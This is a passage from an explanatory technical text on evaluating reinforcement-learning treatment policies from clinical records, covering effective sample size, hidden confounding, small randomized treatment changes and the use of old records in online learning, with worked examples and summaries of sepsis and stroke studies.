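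Scheduling is unusually favorable to random records. Every schedule has the same number of steps, and the reward at each step is exactly that step's contribution to the finishing time. When van Remmerden and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time in a smaller experiment, random records went from slightly best to worst:

| Change to the records | Excess time with random records | Lowest excess time with other records |
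|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Each run has a 10 percent chance of ending at every step | 39.1% | 27.4% |
| Every negative reward becomes −1 | 20.5% | 17.6% |
| The only reward comes at the end | 13.7% | 12.9% |

The differences in the first and last rows are small compared with the variation between runs. Random schedules are also harmless in a simulator, but random treatment in a hospital would be the kind of exploration that learning from records is meant to avoid.

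### Effective sample size

A count of pairs doesn't depend on the policy under evaluation, but the same records can be good for one policy and useless for another. Importance sampling gives each patient a weight w, which is the probability of the patient's recorded treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under the behavior policy. The *effective sample size* is

(Σw)²/Σw².

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples one can extract from the data. It equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight.

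Suppose clinicians give a standard treatment 90 percent of the time and a new one the other 10 percent, and 100 patients split exactly this way.

| Chance of the new treatment under the policy being evaluated | Weight of the 90 standard patients | Weight of the 10 new-treatment patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 2 | 90 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5 | 36 |
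| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Weights multiply over visits. If clinicians make this choice independently at each of five visits, the third-row policy keeps only about 0.36⁵, or 0.6 percent, of the records, which is six patients out of 1,000. The second-row policy, which is closer to what clinicians do, keeps 59 percent.

A high effective sample size can be misleading. With ten patients, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them received the new treatment. All ten would then have a weight of 0.56, and the effective sample size for the third policy would be 10, even though the records would contain nothing about the new treatment, which that policy gives half the time. The average weight reveals the problem, because it would be 0.56 when it should be close to 1.

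The calculation also requires the probabilities of the clinicians' actions. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) points out that treatment logs don't include these, so analysts have to estimate them. If an analyst puts the chance of the new treatment at 5 percent per visit when it was actually 10, the weight of a patient who received it at all five visits will be 32 times what it should be.

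### What clinical studies have found

Much of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every few hours, the learner typically chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) warned early on how little of the data evaluations based on past records use. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared policies that act every one, two, four or eight hours. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes treatments and a separate value estimate is used to choose among them. Outside sepsis, *Confounding Masquerading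 as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used a South Korean stroke registry to study drugs that prevent blood clots.

| Study | Condition | Patients or stays in the evaluation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | Sepsis | 3,855 | 25 |
| Sun and Tang | Sepsis | About 2,760 | 2 to 431, depending on the policy and time step |
| Pei and colleagues | Sepsis | 500 | 1.9 |
| Rhee | Stroke | 44,894 | About 94 |

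The figure of 25 is the average number of patients with a nonzero weight, which is at least as large as the formula's result. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The 25 matching patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a longer stay gives clinicians more opportunities to depart from the policy. In the same data, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors ranked above all the others on one estimate, because the patients who matched it were less ill to begin with.

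The AI Clinician is a well-known system for sepsis treatment. Its developers acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that where the system and the clinicians chose differently, importance sampling allows little inference about either, whoever was right.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate makes the problem worse because it favors policies with small effective sample sizes. Sun and Tang found that estimated values were close to the maximum of 100 when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. One policy with an effective sample size of 2.2 had an estimated value of 96.9, compared with 94.1 for the clinicians. Sun and Tang therefore considered only policies above a minimum effective sample size, which they had to set by hand because there is no standard.

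Pei and colleagues estimate that their policy improves on clinicians by 0.214, with a 95 percent interval from 0.091 to 0.300, on a scale where death is −1 and survival is 1. Their method combines a fitted value function with weighted corrections from the records. One patient had two-thirds of the total weight, even though they capped the probability ratio for each decision at 20, which affected 47 percent of the ratios. The effective sample size was about two patients, so the result depends mostly on the value function. A second estimate agreed, but it used the same value function, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

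At another hospital, Pei and colleagues blended the policy with the clinicians' estimated behavior until the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of patients in a validation set. The estimated gain was smaller, and its interval included zero. They say that none of these figures should be read as a change in mortality.

### Information the clinicians had and the records lack

All these checks assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption would fail if, for example, clinicians treated patients who looked unwell more often but didn't record that they looked unwell.

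| | Patients who look well | Patients who look unwell | All patients, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Number treated | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Recovery rate if treated | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Recovery rate if untreated | 90% | 50% | 82% |

The treatment helps both groups, raising the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points on average. But in the records, the rate is 15 points lower among treated patients because most of them were sicker, a problem called *hidden confounding*. With 100 times as many records, the standard error of the difference would fall from 1.9 points to 0.19, but the estimate would still be −15 points. The diagnostics don't reveal the problem either, since half the patients received each treatment and the effective sample size for a policy of treating everyone is 1,000.

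If we assume nothing about the missing information, the records give only a wide range for each policy's recovery rate. Of the treated patients, 670 recovered, and anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 untreated patients might have recovered with treatment. The recovery rate would therefore be between 33.5 and 83.5 percent if everyone were treated, and between 41 and 91 percent if nobody were. The true rates, 77.5 and 70 percent, are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which policy is better.

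Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder. That judgment has to come from people who know the disease and how clinicians make decisions. Summarizing the records too coarsely can also hide information they contain. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy from the groups, repeating the sorting from a different random start gave the same treatment recommendation only 26 percent of the time.

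Rhee's stroke study shows that even recorded severity can mislead an evaluation. Because the effective sample size was so small, Rhee relied on a fitted value function, which estimated that the learned policy outperformed the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This gain was small, since one point on the seven-point disability scale is worth 0.167 in these units. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes that a model predicted from each patient's condition at admission, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

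Subtracting a number that is fixed before treatment changes every policy's value by the same amount, so an accurate evaluation would have given the same difference between the two policies with or without the subtraction. The drop suggests that part of the apparent treatment effect in the fitted value function was due to severity. The adjusted reward also left out separate terms for death and for very good recovery, which may explain part of the drop. But Rhee found the same pattern with disability after one year, where the final rewards differed only in the baseline prediction and the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

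The *E-value*, a common safeguard, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Rhee's approximate E-value for the first estimate was 18.4, which would normally be reassuring, but it did not reveal the problem because the factor responsible was in the records.

### Small changes to the usual treatment

If coverage is poor, Steier advises reporting a range for the policy's value and not using the policy until more data are available. Some of those data may already exist, such as measurements that a controller discarded but could have stored, or records of the same expert in another environment. A language model developer can generate new responses and have people compare them, but when a mistake could injure someone, the new data have to come from a safer setting.

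One option is to keep the usual rule and add a small random change. Suppose the clinic applies u = −0.7x plus or minus 0.05, choosing the sign at random, and that other influences on the next deviation have a standard deviation of 0.1. After N visits, the standard error of the estimated drug effect b is 0.1/(0.05√N), so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 visits. Doubling the change to 0.1 reduces this to 100 visits.

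If the linear model is right, each change shifts the next deviation by at most 0.05b, and under the usual rule that shift halves at every later visit, so all the changes together never move a patient by more than 0.1b. The clinic needs to know in advance that the usual rule is stable and that b is below some limit. Its records are enough to confirm stability but not to limit b. Because the sign of each change is random, what the clinician sees in a patient can't influence it, so estimating b from the random changes alone also avoids hidden confounding.

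When the choice is between separate treatments, the equivalent is to give each one some probability of being chosen. Jiang and Xie note that importance sampling can then evaluate any policy, although small probabilities lead to large weights. A hospital would have to randomize only among treatments that clinicians consider acceptable, and could then evaluate only policies that stay within those treatments.

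Hakke and colleagues added bounded oscillations to the three agencies' actions during the first 12 steps. They argue that this is safe because the model community settles without intervention, but their evidence comes only from simulation. Their description of the method suggests oscillations of about 5 percent of the largest possible action, whereas the hurricane experiment used 30 percent. Even at that size, the data excited only 17 directions.

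### Inputs chosen to add rank

Random changes spread their information over all directions, including ones the records already cover. An engineer who knows which direction is missing can aim for it. For the clinic with 100 patients on both drugs, that direction is (1, −1), the difference between the drugs' effects. These two experiments raise the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix from 0 to exactly 1:

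| Experiment | Additional patients | Fall in glucose, normally 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One patient on each drug alone | 2 | 4 on drug A, 1 on drug B |
| Half the patients on doses (1.1, 0.9) and half on (0.9, 1.1) | 50 | 5.3 or 4.7 |

The second experiment needs 25 times as many patients, but none of them goes without effective treatment. The model has to be accurate only near the usual doses, though the experiment can't detect an interaction that appears only at very different doses. The clinic doesn't know beforehand that the falls will be 5.3 and 4.7, so it needs a limit on how strong each drug could be.

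The adaptive method described earlier for controllable linear systems chooses each input to break a linear relation in the data, which guarantees full rank in as few steps as possible. The guarantee is proved for noise-free data, and the method doesn't limit how far the inputs push the system. An engineer can often aim for less than full rank, since van Waarde and colleagues show that the information needed depends on the task. For example, if the clinic will only ever compare giving both drugs with giving neither, it doesn't need either experiment.

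### Asking about actions that nobody took

An analyst can narrow some gaps by asking a question instead of trying a new action. In the original clinic, the clinician's behavior shows only that the burden k of a higher dose is between 0 and 9. The analyst could ask whether the clinician would use a substitute insulin that works only half the time. Using it is worthwhile only if k is below 4.5, so either answer halves the range without changing anyone's treatment. This assumes the clinician would do what they say.

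*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) applies this idea to policy evaluation by adding annotations about available actions that were not taken. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 recorded episodes per dataset, the effective sample size reached 994 in the ideal case, where each annotation gave the action's true value under the policy being evaluated. The estimates also ranked the candidate policies almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.995).

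Real experts don't know those values. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it would be the same even if the experts' answers were wrong. Experts who had learned from the patients in the hidden-confounding example might sincerely report that the treatment does harm. Asking experts is physically safe, but acting on their answers could cause harm if they are wrong.

### A limited amount of new experience

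The remaining option is to let the learner act, using the old records to reduce how much it has to try. These records may come from somewhat different conditions, such as another hospital. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the other hospital has 10,000 records, and its average outcome differs from the clinic's by at most 0.05. The old average has a standard error of 0.01 and a possible bias of 0.05, for a total error of about 0.06. The average from the clinic's own patients reaches a standard error of 0.06 after about 280 cases, so the old records are the better guide until then and can be ignored afterward.

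*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) extends this reasoning to sequential decisions whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions. Its algorithm keeps one estimate from the new data and another from all the data, and uses whichever is more reliable. How much the old records help depends on the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix. When this eigenvalue is small, the old records help only if the difference between the old and new environments is proportionally small. The learner needs an upper bound on that difference in advance, which the old records can't supply. In synthetic experiments, the algorithm did much better than learning from new data alone when the environments were similar, and no worse when they were very different.

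Zhang and Sinclair call this use of old data safe in the sense that the total loss during learning has the same guarantee as it would without the old records. Individual actions can still be harmful. They build on an optimistic method, which favors the policy with the highest plausible value. In the earlier choice between a standard treatment and a new one, an optimistic learner picks the new one because it has only four records.

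How much exploration a problem needs depends partly on its structure. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines *coverability* as the lowest concentrability coefficient that any dataset could achieve for all policies at once. If coverability is low and the class of value functions is complete, a learner can explore efficiently without seeing such a dataset. In the original clinic, when every patient arrives with high glucose, the largest occupancies that any policy can give the four state-action pairs are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Records in these proportions have a coefficient of 2.9, and no other proportions give a lower one. So the clinic could learn everything from few visits, but it would have to leave high glucose untreated in some of them.

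Every problem has a dataset that covers only the best policy, namely the data that policy would produce. The existence of such a dataset therefore doesn't help a learner that has to explore, or show that the problem is easy.

A clinic can instead estimate the most a trial would put at risk and decide with its patients whether that is acceptable. In the earlier example, the new treatment had an average reward of 0.75 after four patients, with a margin of 0.50, and the standard treatment had a lowest plausible value of 0.57. If the average stayed at 0.75, the new treatment's lowest plausible value would pass 0.57 after 31 patients, so a trial would need 27 more. By the earlier calculation, the new treatment is worse by at most 0.38 per patient. If a reward of 1 means recovery, the expected result of the trial would be at most about ten fewer recoveries than if those 27 patients received the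 standard treatment.
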